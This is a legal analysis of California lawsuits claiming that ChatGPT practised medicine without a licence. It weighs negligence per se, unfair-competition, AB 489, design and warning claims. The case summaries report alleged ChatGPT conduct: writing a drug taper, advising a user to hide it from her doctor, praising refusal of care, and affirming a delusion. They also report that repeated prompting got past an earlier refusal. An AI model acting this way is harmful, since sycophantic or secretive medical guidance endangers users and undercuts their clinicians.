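On January 7, 2026, OpenAI announced a dedicated health section of ChatGPT that brings in the user's own health information. Its announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), reported that hundreds of millions of people were asking ChatGPT health and wellness questions each week. Users could connect their electronic medical records, wearable devices and wellness apps, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health to Review Test Results, Diets* (2026). Access began with a waitlist, and on July 23 OpenAI announced that it was launching the feature for adults in the United States on the web and on iPhones and iPads.

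ChatGPT Health does not give formal diagnoses, and OpenAI says in fine print quoted in Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health as a ‘Dedicated Space’ for Medical Questions* that it does not intend the product for diagnosing or treating any health condition. But section 2038 also covers informal attempts at diagnosis, so if a user connects his blood tests and asks what is wrong with him, the answer he gets will matter more than the disclaimer.

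The product also makes it hard to call medical questions a misuse of ChatGPT. With a user's records, ChatGPT would have more of the information a doctor reads before changing a dose. That could make its answers safer, but it would also make them more specific to that user, and therefore closer to medical practice.

Rosenthal can use only part of this. ChatGPT Health did not exist when he was allegedly harmed, so its marketing cannot have persuaded him to trust ChatGPT. That marketing is better evidence of how OpenAI saw its users by the start of 2026. For his own case, he would need documents from 2025 showing that OpenAI already knew people were using ChatGPT to make decisions about their prescriptions.

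## Which legal claims can carry the theory?

Ordinary negligence is probably the best claim for Rosenthal's theory, because the licensing law could help show how careful OpenAI had to be. California has no separate claim for damages for the unlicensed practice of medicine, so his lawyers must use the alleged violation to support another claim. They can also sue over ChatGPT's design and warnings, and those claims could succeed even if a court finds that ChatGPT never practiced medicine.

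### What has Rosenthal pleaded?

The press accounts don't list the causes of action in Rosenthal's complaint. CBS News mentions only an alleged violation of California law, and the Turkish articles don't tie his arguments to particular claims. He may have pleaded every claim his allegations could support, or only one or two.

Scott Winters's suit shows how lawyers plead the theory. ArentFox Schiff lists "the unauthorized practice of medicine" among his eight claims. But the complaint itself, Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc*, labels that claim "Negligence" and cites section 2052 as one of the laws that OpenAI allegedly broke. The lawyers had a good reason to plead it that way, since a separate claim for unlicensed practice would probably not survive a demurrer.

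### Why isn't the crime enough?

In California, a person can sue under a statute only if the legislature meant to create a private right of action. The state's supreme court applied this rule in *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010), where a card dealer claimed that his employer broke a tip law by making dealers share their tips. The court held that the law gave him no right to sue, but that he might still have a common-law claim, such as one for taking his property. Rosenthal is in much the same position under section 2052.

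Section 1029.8 of the Code of Civil Procedure comes closest to giving Rosenthal a right to sue. According to Justia's *2011 California Code* (2011), it applies to an unlicensed person who injures someone by performing services that require a license, including services in the healing arts. According to Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), such a person owes triple damages, but the extra money can't exceed $10,000. If Rosenthal's losses came to $200,000, he would get $210,000, not $600,000. The judge may also make the defendant pay Rosenthal's attorney's fees, which could be worth far more than the extra $10,000.

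Section 1029.8 also provides that it does not "confer an additional cause of action". A federal magistrate judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, nevertheless described it as a private right of action in *Yokell v. Draper* (2018), though an article on JD Supra points out that the text states the opposite. It seems safer to follow the text, under which Rosenthal would first have to win on some other claim and could then use section 1029.8 to increase the award.

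He would also need to show that OpenAI itself was the unlicensed practitioner. In *Rony v. Costa* (2012), a landowner had an unlicensed contractor cut a neighbor's tree, and the trial court ordered the landowner to pay $50,148 in attorney's fees. The California Court of Appeal reversed the award because section 1029.8 does not make one person pay fees for another's lack of a license, according to California Attorney's Fees' *Unlicensed Contractors*. If a court were to treat ChatGPT as the practitioner and OpenAI as only its user, OpenAI could cite that case.

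### Negligence per se

Negligence per se lets a plaintiff use a broken safety law to create a presumption that the defendant was negligent. The plaintiff still brings an ordinary negligence claim, but no longer has to prove carelessness from scratch. Under Public.Law's *Evidence Code section 669*, the presumption arises if:

- the defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation
- the violation caused a death or an injury to a person or property
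- the injury resulted from the kind of event that the law was designed to prevent
- the injured person belongs to the class of people whom the law was meant to protect

Rosenthal does not have to wait for a prosecutor to charge OpenAI. In a civil case he needs to show only that a violation was more likely than not, a much lower standard than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The jury usually decides whether a violation happened, according to the official guidance in Justia's *CACI No. 419. Presumption of Negligence per se (Causation Only at Issue)* (2003), one of California's standard jury instructions. Judges normally decide what harm a law is meant to prevent and whom it protects, so OpenAI could challenge those points before trial.

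To prove the violation, Rosenthal would rely on the alleged advice about drugs, doses and the mood stabilizer. If the jury decides that the advice was only information, or that OpenAI was not the one practicing medicine, the presumption does not arise.

**Causation.** Rosenthal alleges that his condition worsened after he stopped the drug and that he then spent weeks in hospital. That sequence fits his theory, but people with mood disorders also relapse for other reasons.

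Tech Justice Law says section 2052 guards against injury from medical services provided by people without the training to provide them. A psychiatric crisis after bad advice about a psychiatric drug closely fits that description. The fit is weaker if Rosenthal fell ill mainly because he became dependent on the chatbot and withdrew from other people, since the licensing law is meant to prevent incompetent treatment, not compulsive use of an app.

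**The protected class** should be the easiest part to establish, because a man asking about his own prescription is the sort of person the court in *Bowland* thought licensing protects.

#### How OpenAI could rebut the presumption

If Rosenthal proves all this, OpenAI has to prove that it was careful. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Evidence Code*, a defendant can do so by showing that it did what a person of ordinary prudence "who desired to comply with the law" might have done in similar circumstances.

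OpenAI's best evidence might be its published rule that models should give information without giving regulated advice. The company would need to show that it trained ChatGPT to follow the rule, tested whether it did, and dealt with the failures it found. OpenAI's internal testing records could therefore matter as much as Rosenthal's chats.

### Does a missing license prove carelessness?

Courts have argued for a century about whether practicing without a license is evidence of negligence. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a chiropractor with no license to practice medicine treated a woman nine times, and she became paralyzed. The trial judge told jurors they could treat the missing license as some evidence of negligence. New York's highest court disagreed and ordered a new trial. It reasoned that the lack of a license had not injured her, and that the chiropractor was liable only if he had treated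 her without proper care and skill.

OpenAI could argue that a certificate would not have changed what ChatGPT told Rosenthal. Similarly, if an unlicensed driver is waiting at a red light and another car hits him from behind, he has broken the law by driving, but a license would not have prevented the crash.

The best reply is that section 2052 forbids treating people without a certificate, not merely lacking one, so a patient hurt by the treatment was hurt by the violation. Judge Crane, who dissented in *Brown*, thought the legislature had required licenses to prevent exactly this sort of injury. New York's legislature later changed the rule by statute, so that practicing medicine without a license is now prima facie evidence of negligence (enough to support a verdict unless the defendant answers it) when the treatment contributed to the injury.

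That reply also has a weakness. A licensed psychiatrist could properly agree to stop a mood stabilizer because of its side effects, and nobody would presume carelessness if the patient then relapsed. If an unlicensed adviser said the same thing with the same result, the presumption would apply, and evidence of skill might not rebut it, since the rebuttal in section 669 is about trying to comply with the law. A judge who found that too harsh could follow *Brown* and require proof that the advice itself was bad.

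California law doesn't clearly settle the question. Section 669 helps Rosenthal because it makes no exception for licensing laws, but it requires the violation to have caused the injury. Section 1029.8 has a similar requirement. The leading cases on section 2052 don't help much because they arose from state enforcement, and no court had to decide whether a missing license proved carelessness toward a patient.

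If a California court follows *Brown*, the presumption will be nearly useless to Rosenthal. He will have to prove that ChatGPT's advice was incompetent before he can use the presumption, and by then he will have proved most of an ordinary negligence case. Justia's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se* confirms that a plaintiff who can't use the presumption may still prove negligence by other means.

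*Brown* could also help Rosenthal, because the court thought that a person who offers treatment without a license should meet the same standard of care as those who offer it lawfully. On that reasoning, he could lose the argument about the license and still ask a jury to compare ChatGPT with a careful doctor.

### The Unfair Competition Law

The Unfair Competition Law (UCL) forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Its "unlawful" category is the most direct way to use section 2052, because a plaintiff can sue over a violation of almost any other law, including a criminal law that doesn't itself give anyone a right to sue. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), for example, the Supreme Court of California let a private group sue a supermarket chain under the UCL over cigarette sales to minors. Rosenthal would not have to prove carelessness, so the objection from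 *Brown* would not arise.

The difficulty is money. Since 2004, when California voters tightened the UCL, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property as a result of the unlawful practice. Pain, fear and weeks in hospital don't count by themselves. Rosenthal could point to a few kinds of loss:

- **Subscription fees.** ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month in 2025, so seven months would come to $140. The press accounts do not mention whether he paid for ChatGPT or used the free version.
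- **Medical bills.** These could be much larger, but he would have paid them to a hospital. They might give him the right to sue without giving him a right to get the money back from OpenAI.
- **Personal data.** Tech Justice Law argues that Winters paid for ChatGPT with valuable data, which OpenAI used to train its models. This would help users of the free version, but a court would have to accept that giving up the data cost the user money or property.

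Even a complete victory would bring Rosenthal little money. On this claim, private plaintiffs can get restitution (the return of what the defendant took from them) but no compensation for injuries. A judge decides the claim without a jury.

The more valuable remedy is an injunction. Winters wants a court to order clear safety warnings, an automatic end to conversations about self-harm, and the deletion of models built from his conversations and those of other vulnerable users. Rosenthal's lawyers could ask for an order closer to the one in *Andrews*, which barred advice about medication. OpenAI could answer that the conduct has already stopped. In a case over a student's overdose, it told Bloomberg Law that the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. That answer would fail if the current version still gives personal dosing advice.

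Public officials can bring UCL cases without having lost anything. The California Attorney General lists a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, as well as an injunction. If a court counted each unlawful reply as a violation, OpenAI could owe up to $2.5 million for 1,000 replies, but Rosenthal would not receive that money.

The UCL's other two routes depend less on section 2052. Winters alleges that OpenAI acted unfairly by evading the policy behind the licensing laws, and fraudulently by leading reasonable customers to think that ChatGPT was qualified to give medical advice. Rosenthal would still have to show lost money on either route.

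### AB 489

AB 489 sounds made for this case, but it probably came too late for Rosenthal. The law added section 4999.9 to the Business and Professions Code and took effect on January 1, 2026. It does two main things, according to the text that Tech Justice Law quotes:

- It extends California's existing bans on misleading health care titles to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses those titles in its advertising or functions. An unlicensed person may not use "M.D." to suggest a license, for example, and now a chatbot's developer may not have it do so either.
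- It bans any term, letter or phrase implying that the AI's advice comes from "a natural person in possession of the appropriate license".

A terrible dosing schedule would not violate either ban by itself, so Tech Justice Law alleges that ChatGPT implied it was licensed through its confident clinical tone and its use of Winters's medical history. That argument seems weak, because a tone is not a "term, letter, or phrase", and a user can find a program authoritative while knowing that no human is writing the replies. A message such as "as your psychiatrist, I recommend" would be much better evidence, but nobody has reported one in Rosenthal's chats.

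The state's health licensing boards enforce AB 489, and its text does not give injured users a right to sue. Winters's lawyers argue that this doesn't matter, because a violation can support negligence per se under section 669 even if the statute has no private right of action. They are right about how section 669 works. The UCL can also borrow laws that private plaintiffs can't enforce directly.

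But neither route solves the timing problem. Unlike AB 316, which governs courtroom arguments, AB 489 regulates conduct, so it almost certainly doesn't apply to what ChatGPT told Rosenthal in 2025. It would matter only if Rosenthal kept using ChatGPT in 2026 and it then posed as a licensed human, or if he wanted an injunction against such conduct now.

### Claims that don't need the licensing theory

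#### Defective design

In a strict liability claim, Rosenthal would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. He could argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. For the second argument, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

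Winters blames ChatGPT's humanlike manner, sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user), stored memories, and replies that encourage the user to keep talking. Rosenthal's reported argument about engagement is similar. An agreeable chatbot is especially risky for someone who wants to quit a drug, because he may be looking for permission. Rosenthal's lawyers could propose a safer design in which ChatGPT stops discussing doses when a user mentions quitting a psychiatric drug and urges the user to call the prescriber. Winters alleges that OpenAI could already end conversations automatically and did so for copyright requests.

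OpenAI would probably answer that many people benefit from frank answers about their drugs, including people who can't get an appointment. If a chatbot refused every question about stopping a drug, some users might quit without learning that sudden withdrawal can be dangerous. This is a serious argument against a blanket refusal, but a weaker one against a design that gives the warning and declines to write a schedule for stopping the drug.

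It is also unclear whether ChatGPT is a product. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a case unrelated to Scott Winters, two people relied on a mushroom guide, ate what they had picked and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable because product liability law does not cover the ideas in a book. The court suggested that software that fails to work as intended might be different. Rosenthal's lawyers would therefore do better to challenge features such as memory and sycophancy than a false statement about a drug.

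This claim also conflicts with the licensing theory. California courts don't apply strict product liability to doctors' professional services, so if Rosenthal shows that OpenAI was practicing medicine, he weakens his argument that ChatGPT is a product. He can plead both claims in the alternative, but his lawyers will have to be careful about how they describe ChatGPT to a jury.

#### Failure to warn

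A manufacturer must warn customers about dangers it knew of, or could have known of given the science of the time. It generally doesn't have to warn about obvious dangers. OpenAI could argue that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes and that ChatGPT's label told users to check important information.

Rosenthal might answer that the label did not describe the danger he faced. Knowing that a program sometimes gets facts wrong is different from knowing that it may endorse a bad decision about a psychiatric drug, or that a user can become dependent on it. Winters's lawyers argue for prominent warnings that ChatGPT's medical advice can be inaccurate and should not replace professional care.

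It is harder to prove that a better warning would have changed what Rosenthal did. By his own account, he had come to treat ChatGPT as an adviser on his treatment. A sentence at the bottom of the screen might not have stopped him. A warning in the conversation when he mentioned the mood stabilizer would have been more likely to.

#### Ordinary negligence

To prove ordinary negligence, Rosenthal must show that OpenAI owed him a duty of reasonable care, breached that duty, and harmed him as a result. He does not have to show that OpenAI practiced medicine or that ChatGPT is a product.

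He can describe the carelessness in two ways. He can judge the advice by a doctor's standard and ask whether a careful clinician would have supported his decision without contacting the prescriber. An expert witness could explain to a jury what a careful clinician would have done. He can also judge OpenAI's own decisions by the standard of a careful technology company. Winters alleges, for example, that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety testing and should have built hard stops for conversations that involve medical care.

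Even if section 2052 creates no presumption, Rosenthal's lawyers could cite it as evidence that sensible people already knew advice about prescription drugs is dangerous enough to require a license. This is a modest use of the licensing law, but it avoids most of the arguments about whether software can be a person and what the legislature meant by "prescribe".

Negligence and product liability claims can bring full compensation for medical bills, lost earnings and suffering. Punitive damages are also possible if Rosenthal proves by clear and convincing evidence that OpenAI consciously disregarded users' safety. OpenAI might owe more than a doctor would for the same mistake, because California's cap on pain and suffering damages in malpractice cases protects licensed providers.

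### Did the advice cause the hospital stay?

Every claim for compensation depends on causation. In California, the defendant's conduct must have been a substantial factor in the harm. It need not be the only cause or the main one, but it generally isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

Rosenthal has to prove that ChatGPT's advice contributed to his decision to stop the mood stabilizer, and that stopping it contributed to his breakdown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 similar patients relapse within six months while taking the drug, and 50 of every 100 relapse after quitting. Quitting then accounts for 30 of the 50 relapses, so there is a 60% chance that it caused any one of them. Suppose also that there is a 70% chance that Rosenthal would have stayed on the drug without ChatGPT's encouragement. Juries don't multiply these chances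 together, but OpenAI's experts might. If the two chances are independent, the probability that ChatGPT's advice led to the relapse is only 42%, even though each step is more likely than not.

The evidence for the first link would mostly concern timing. If Rosenthal had already stopped refilling his prescription when he first mentioned it to ChatGPT, his case would be much weaker. If he hesitated, ChatGPT encouraged him and he quit the next day, that would be strong evidence for him. His history matters too, because if he had quit the drug before, he might well have done so again without ChatGPT.

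The alleged errors about drug interactions need separate proof. Rosenthal would have to show that he took a combination of drugs because of what ChatGPT told him, and that this combination made him ill. No one can judge how plausible that is without knowing which drugs were involved.

His emotional dependence could also support an argument that heavy use of ChatGPT damaged his mental health regardless of the drugs. That would help the design claim, but not a claim based on section 2052. OpenAI could respond that worsening illness made him use ChatGPT more.

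### How much was Rosenthal's own fault?

California reduces a plaintiff's damages by his share of the fault, and even a plaintiff who was mostly to blame can recover something. If a jury set Rosenthal's losses at $500,000 and found him 40% responsible, he would get $300,000. The same reduction applies in strict liability cases.

OpenAI would argue that Rosenthal was partly at fault because he had a doctor and a prescription, and allegedly relied on a program that warned users about mistakes. If he hid his diagnosis from ChatGPT, or kept asking until he got the answer he wanted, a jury might blame him more. His lawyers could respond that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be trusted, and that poor judgment is a foreseeable effect of the illness he was asking about. That illness would be an odd reason to excuse OpenAI for bad psychiatric advice.

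OpenAI could also ask the jury to assign part of the blame to the prescribing doctor if the doctor knew that Rosenthal had stopped the drug but did nothing. In California, each party at fault pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering, so this could reduce what OpenAI owes even if Rosenthal never sued the doctor.

| Claim | What Rosenthal must prove | What he could win | Weakest point |
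|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence per se, using section 2052 | OpenAI practiced medicine without a license, and this caused the kind of harm that the law guards against | Compensation, plus up to $10,000 and possibly attorney's fees under section 1029.8 | A court may decide that the missing license did not cause his injury |
| UCL, "unlawful" route | OpenAI broke section 2052 or another law, and he lost money or property as a result | An injunction and a refund | He may have paid OpenAI little or nothing |
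| AB 489, through negligence per se or the UCL | ChatGPT used a health care title or implied that a licensed human was advising him | Whatever the underlying claim allows | The law took effect after the alleged harm |
| Defective design | ChatGPT is a product, and its unsafe design harmed him | Compensation and possibly punitive damages | A court may treat ChatGPT as a service or a source of information |
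| Failure to warn | OpenAI knew or could have known of the danger, and a proper warning would have changed what he did | Compensation and possibly punitive damages | He might have ignored a better warning |
| Ordinary negligence | OpenAI owed him reasonable care and harmed him by failing to take it | Compensation and possibly punitive damages | He might have stopped the drug and relapsed anyway |

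## How have other ChatGPT users pleaded the same theory?

Plaintiffs in four other lawsuits filed in San Francisco in 2026 also allege that ChatGPT practiced medicine without a license. Three of the suits make the allegation in a separate numbered claim, but each is a negligence claim that relies on the licensing law. The fourth suit, by the parents of Bowen Wan, is the closest to Rosenthal's because it also concerns a patient who stopped taking a prescribed drug. Wan's parents sued on October 27, after Rosenthal, so Rosenthal's lawyers can't have modeled his complaint on theirs.

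No court has decided whether any of these plaintiffs' accounts is true.

### What did ChatGPT allegedly advise?

#### Sam Nelson

Sam Nelson was a 19-year-old psychology student at the University of California, Merced. He used ChatGPT for homework and later asked it about recreational drugs. ChatGPT refused to help him with drugs in early 2024, but his parents allege that this changed after OpenAI released GPT-4o that May. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, they allege that the new model recommended doses, predicted effects based on his weight and drug history, and stored a note that he had a severe substance use disorder.

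On May 31, 2025, Nelson felt sick after taking one substance, and ChatGPT allegedly suggested a prescription drug for the nausea. Earlier in the same conversation, it had warned him that mixing drugs of this kind can stop breathing. Nelson died that day. According to Gizmodo, a toxicology report found that he probably died from a mixture that also included alcohol, so OpenAI might ask whether he had told ChatGPT he was drinking.

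Much of this advice doesn't fit section 2052 well, because the section concerns treating the sick and treating physical or mental conditions, and a student who wants a stronger high isn't asking for treatment. The advice about nausea fits much better, because nausea is a physical condition and ChatGPT allegedly named a drug and a dose to relieve it.

#### Michael Lines

Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, became manic in early 2025. According to Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, ChatGPT encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ. In late March he overdosed on several medications and spent almost two weeks in hospital.

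The medical advice described in Lines's licensing count came afterward. On April 20 he asked about pain from drop foot, a weakness that makes it hard to lift the front of the foot. ChatGPT told him the pain might be a "good sign", but also recommended seeing a practitioner. Three days later it called his severe nerve pain "an unpredictable diva", explained the pain and discussed his medication.

That advice can't have caused an overdose that had already happened. His lawyers allege that it contributed to his "ongoing injuries", but in that count they don't name a treatment he missed or a drug he took because of it. Elsewhere they allege that ChatGPT made treatment plans for his bipolar disorder. If he followed one of those plans before the overdose, his licensing claim would be much stronger.

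#### Scott Winters

Scott Winters, the pastor from Florida, alleges the widest range of medical advice. In March 2025 ChatGPT wrote him a dosing schedule for supplements to treat a gut disorder. That June he had a dizzy spell at home, and four days later another one forced him to stop mid-sermon. ChatGPT allegedly told him that he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to recover in his recliner. It also told him when to take one prescription drug and approved his taking two antidepressants together.

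When Winters told ChatGPT that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". On July 13 he nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, with blood clots in both lungs.

Tech Justice Law describes two ways the advice could have caused this. The first is that weeks in the recliner produced the clots, and Winters's doctors blamed his lack of movement. The second is that the advice delayed his diagnosis. His doctors also thought smaller clots might have caused the earlier dizziness, in which case ChatGPT's advice may have kept him from seeing someone who could have found them.

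The two explanations partly conflict. If clots caused the first dizzy spells, the recliner did not start the problem, because he had not yet retreated to it. But the delay would matter more, since he would have had a treatable condition for about six weeks. OpenAI can point out that an emergency crew examined him after the sermon and thought he seemed stable.

#### Bowen Wan

Bowen Wan, 31, worked at Amazon, which had told her it was eliminating her job. According to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), she worried that her epilepsy drug was affecting her speech and wanted to be more fluent in job interviews. Her parents allege that GPT-4o gave her a plan, beginning on January 16, 2026, to taper off the drug within weeks.

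Wan had a doctor's appointment on January 29. ChatGPT allegedly advised her not to mention the taper and praised her for declining a blood test that would have measured the drug in her body. She died on or about February 12. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and a test after her death found a level of the drug far below the laboratory's stated range.

The drug's official label warns that stopping abruptly may increase seizures, and advises doctors to reduce the dose gradually. OpenAI could argue that the alleged plan was also gradual. But the label's instructions for withdrawing the drug don't help a patient decide whether to stop taking it. A doctor who knew Wan's history of seizures might have refused to stop the drug, or replaced it with another.

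### Was Winters's suit the first?

Winters filed on July 22, three weeks after Lines and ten weeks after Nelson's parents. PPC Land lists negligence based on the unauthorized practice of medicine among the parents' nine claims, so they used the theory before Winters did. The journalist Small (2026) nevertheless called Winters's case "reportedly the first lawsuit of its kind" in *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI*.

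Winters's suit may still be the first of the group to center on a user asking ChatGPT what was wrong with him and what to do about it, the questions people ask a doctor. Nelson mostly asked about recreational drugs, and Lines's main injury was a suicide attempt.

### How is the licensing count in Winters built?

Winters's fifth cause of action is titled "Negligence (Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code §§ 2052, 4999.9)". The second citation is to AB 489. In the key sentence of this claim, Tech Justice Law accuses the defendants of "engaging in the unauthorized practice of medicine without a valid physician's or surgeon's certificate."

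That sentence does not by itself give Winters a right to damages, so the lawyers base a negligence per se claim on it. They go through the claim's four conditions for section 2052 and again for AB 489, "independently and in the alternative", so the count can survive if a judge rejects one of the two laws.

The design is sensible, but the lawyers could have used section 2052 better. They summarize it as a ban on practicing medicine, trying to practice it, or holding oneself out as practicing it. They leave out the ban on diagnosing, treating or prescribing for a person's condition, which the court in *Bowland* treated as a separate prohibition. That ban best fits a chatbot that names a disorder and writes a dosing schedule, so Rosenthal's lawyers would do well to quote it.

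The count also uses its two examples, ChatGPT's clinical tone and its use of his medical history, to support the claim under AB 489, the weaker law. Both would be at least as useful as evidence that ChatGPT was diagnosing him. The supplement schedule, the dysautonomia diagnosis and the antidepressant advice appear earlier in the complaint, and the count only incorporates them by reference.

Another paragraph seems to contain a mistake. The lawyers want to show that OpenAI can't use the exemption for alternative practitioners, which excludes anyone who recommends stopping a prescribed drug or willfully treats people in a dangerous way. But they wrote that the defendants "did not" do these things, which taken literally helps OpenAI. Lines's complaint has the same error. A judge would probably let the lawyers correct it, and OpenAI would still have trouble qualifying for the exemption because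 it requires a signed disclosure from each client.

A more serious question is whether all the defendants practiced medicine, as the lawyers allege in this count. The defendants include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and unnamed employees and investors. The allegation is plausible for the company that runs ChatGPT, but it is hard to see how an investor practiced medicine by pressing for an earlier launch.

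### What changed from suit to suit?

Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center worked on all of the first three suits and reused a lot of text. Lines's complaint mentions "Sam's death", apparently a leftover from the Nelson case. Winters's lawyers ask for damages under a statute meant for the estates of people who have died, though Winters is alive. The theory's appearance in three suits is weak evidence that it is sound, because they reflect one group's confidence in it rather than three independent legal judgments.

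| Suit and filing date | Role of the licensing theory | Laws cited | Orders sought, besides damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson, May 12 | Its own negligence count | AB 489, and probably section 2052 | Refusal of questions about illegal drugs, an automatic end to chats during medical crises, safety warnings, and a pause of ChatGPT Health |
| Lines, July 1 | Its own negligence count, and support for the "unfair" part of the UCL claim | Section 2052 and AB 489 | A refund, an automatic end to chats about suicide methods, warnings about dependency, and quarterly audits |
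| Winters, July 22 | Its own negligence count, and the basis of the "unlawful" part of the UCL claim | Section 2052 and AB 489 | Refusal of questions about diagnosis and treatment, destruction or withdrawal of GPT-4o, and a pause of health products until outside auditors approve them |
| Wan, October 27 | An allegation that press accounts do not tie to a particular claim | Not reported | Changes to ChatGPT's safeguards for medical advice |

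The lawyers in the Nelson suit alleged that ChatGPT "engaged in the unlicensed practice of medicine" by recommending doses, according to Bloomberg Law. Press accounts of the suit mention AB 489 but not section 2052. The lawyers probably cited both, as they did in their next two complaints.

In Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, Matthew Bergman, one of the family's lawyers, said that ChatGPT had "no license, no training, and no moral compass", yet gave advice as a doctor would. Nelson's mother, Leila Turner-Scott, said that if ChatGPT had been a person, it would be in prison. The theory is hard to apply to ChatGPT because it isn't a person.

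The lawyers gave the licensing law a bigger role in the UCL claim in Winters than they had in Lines. In Lines, they based the "unlawful" part of the claim on the crime of encouraging suicide, and used the licensing law only to argue that OpenAI had acted unfairly. In Winters, they based the "unlawful" part on a violation of the licensing law itself, section 2052. This is a better use of the law, because a judge who finds a violation doesn't then have to weigh whether OpenAI's conduct was unfair.

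They also corrected the citation supporting the point about unlicensed medicine. Lines's complaint cited a section on disciplining psychologists, but Winters's cited the section on doctors.

#### A second licensing law

Tech Justice Law also accuses OpenAI of practicing psychology without a license, as part of Winters's UCL claim. California's definition of psychotherapy includes using psychological methods to help people change their feelings and behavior. Winters's lawyers allege that ChatGPT did this by asking open-ended questions and displaying empathy.

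This could help Rosenthal, since his complaint reportedly concerns guidance on his mental health. Psychologists in California can't prescribe drugs, so advice about the mood stabilizer would still belong under section 2052. But if ChatGPT spent months discussing his moods and how to cope with them, the psychology law might cover conversations that the ban on unlicensed medicine does not clearly reach. Relying on that law would again raise the problem of ordinary friendship, because friends also ask open-ended questions and show empathy.

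#### From dosing to diagnosis and back

The advice varied more from case to case than the legal theory did. The Nelson case is mainly about dosing. The licensing count in Lines's case concerns explanations of pain, which are closer to diagnosis. Winters alleges a wrong diagnosis, a treatment plan, a delay in getting care and some dosing advice. The claim by Wan's parents is again about dosing, but for a drug that a doctor had prescribed for a serious illness.

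Dosing is the easiest of these to prove, because the chat log shows whether ChatGPT gave an amount and a time. Delay is harder, because a person who tells a worried friend to wait a few days before seeing a doctor isn't practicing medicine. Winters needs a diagnosis to show that ChatGPT did more than reassure him. ChatGPT allegedly gave him one, naming his condition and defending that conclusion with what it called "diagnostic clues".

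Wan's case is also the only one of the four in which the alleged advice came after AB 489 took effect. The other three plaintiffs have the same timing problem as Rosenthal, because everything that hurt them happened in 2025. Law360 reports only the general allegation of unlicensed practice, and nobody has reported that ChatGPT told Wan a licensed human was advising her. Unless it told her something like that, AB 489 still wouldn't help her parents much.

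#### What the plaintiffs want

All four suits seek compensation and punitive damages, but the court orders they request vary widely. None of the orders Lines specifically requests would restrict medical advice, which suggests that the licensing theory is secondary in his case. He also seeks a refund of what he paid for ChatGPT Plus from at least May 2024 through June 2025, which would be about $280 at $20 a month.

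Winters's request is much broader. His lawyers want "hard-coded refusals" for questions about diagnosis and treatment that no user can get around. Read literally, this would stop ChatGPT from telling a parent how to treat a mild sunburn. The licensing law doesn't require this, because it allows general information and family remedies. An order against personal dosing schedules for prescription drugs would fit section 2052 better, and would cover what Wan's parents allege.

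### How has OpenAI answered?

OpenAI told reporters that Nelson's death was "heartbreaking", that he had used a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical or mental health care. It also told Scripps News that ChatGPT had at first refused to give him guidance on substance abuse but answered after further prompts.

The refusal could help either side. It suggests that Nelson kept asking, which could reduce what his parents recover. But it also shows that ChatGPT could recognize a dangerous question and decline it. His parents allege that OpenAI weakened this protection when it released GPT-4o, and cite instructions for the model to inform users about drugs without trying to change their minds.

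In response to Winters, OpenAI said ChatGPT is not designed to stand in for a healthcare provider, CBS News reported. The company does not appear to have commented publicly on Lines's suit.

After Wan's parents sued, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said Wan had used an older version that was no longer available, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI was still offering that version, GPT-4o, while she was allegedly following the plan, and retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, about a day after she died. The retirement may be a reason not to order changes to GPT-4o, but it isn't a defense to a claim for damages.

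OpenAI doesn't directly address the licensing theory in any of these replies. It has said what ChatGPT is for, but not whether a tapering schedule written for one patient is medical treatment. This is normal for a company that has just been sued, and its court filings will matter more than its statements to the press.

### Which suit is closest to Rosenthal's?

Wan's case is the closest to Rosenthal's on the facts. Both people had a doctor and a prescription, and both allegedly stopped taking the drug with ChatGPT's help. Both risked their illness returning or getting worse. Nelson's case, unlike these two, raises the question of whether advice about recreational drugs is medicine.

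The biggest difference between the cases is that Wan's parents allege ChatGPT designed her taper and advised her to hide it from her doctor, while Rosenthal alleges it supported his decision to stop. The taper schedule gives Wan's parents much better evidence of prescribing than Rosenthal has, unless his chats contain specific instructions. The alleged advice about secrecy also helps them with causation, because it explains why her doctor didn't step in. It is unclear whether Rosenthal's doctor knew that he had stopped.

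Rosenthal has some advantages in proving causation. He can testify about when he decided to stop taking his medication and whether he would have stopped anyway, while Wan's parents must rely mostly on her messages. The medical link may also be easier to prove if he was taking the drug for bipolar disorder, because people with that condition often relapse after stopping a mood stabilizer. Sudden unexpected death in epilepsy is rare and can happen even to people who take their medication, although uncontrolled seizures increase the risk. The low level of the drug in Wan's blood is good evidence that she had reduced her dose, but weaker evidence that the reduction killed her.

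Her parents have far better records than anyone has reported in Rosenthal's case. They can cite a start date for the plan, a medical appointment, a refused blood test and a laboratory result. They also have a finding from the medical examiner, who has no stake in the lawsuit, though press accounts don't suggest that the examiner blamed the taper.

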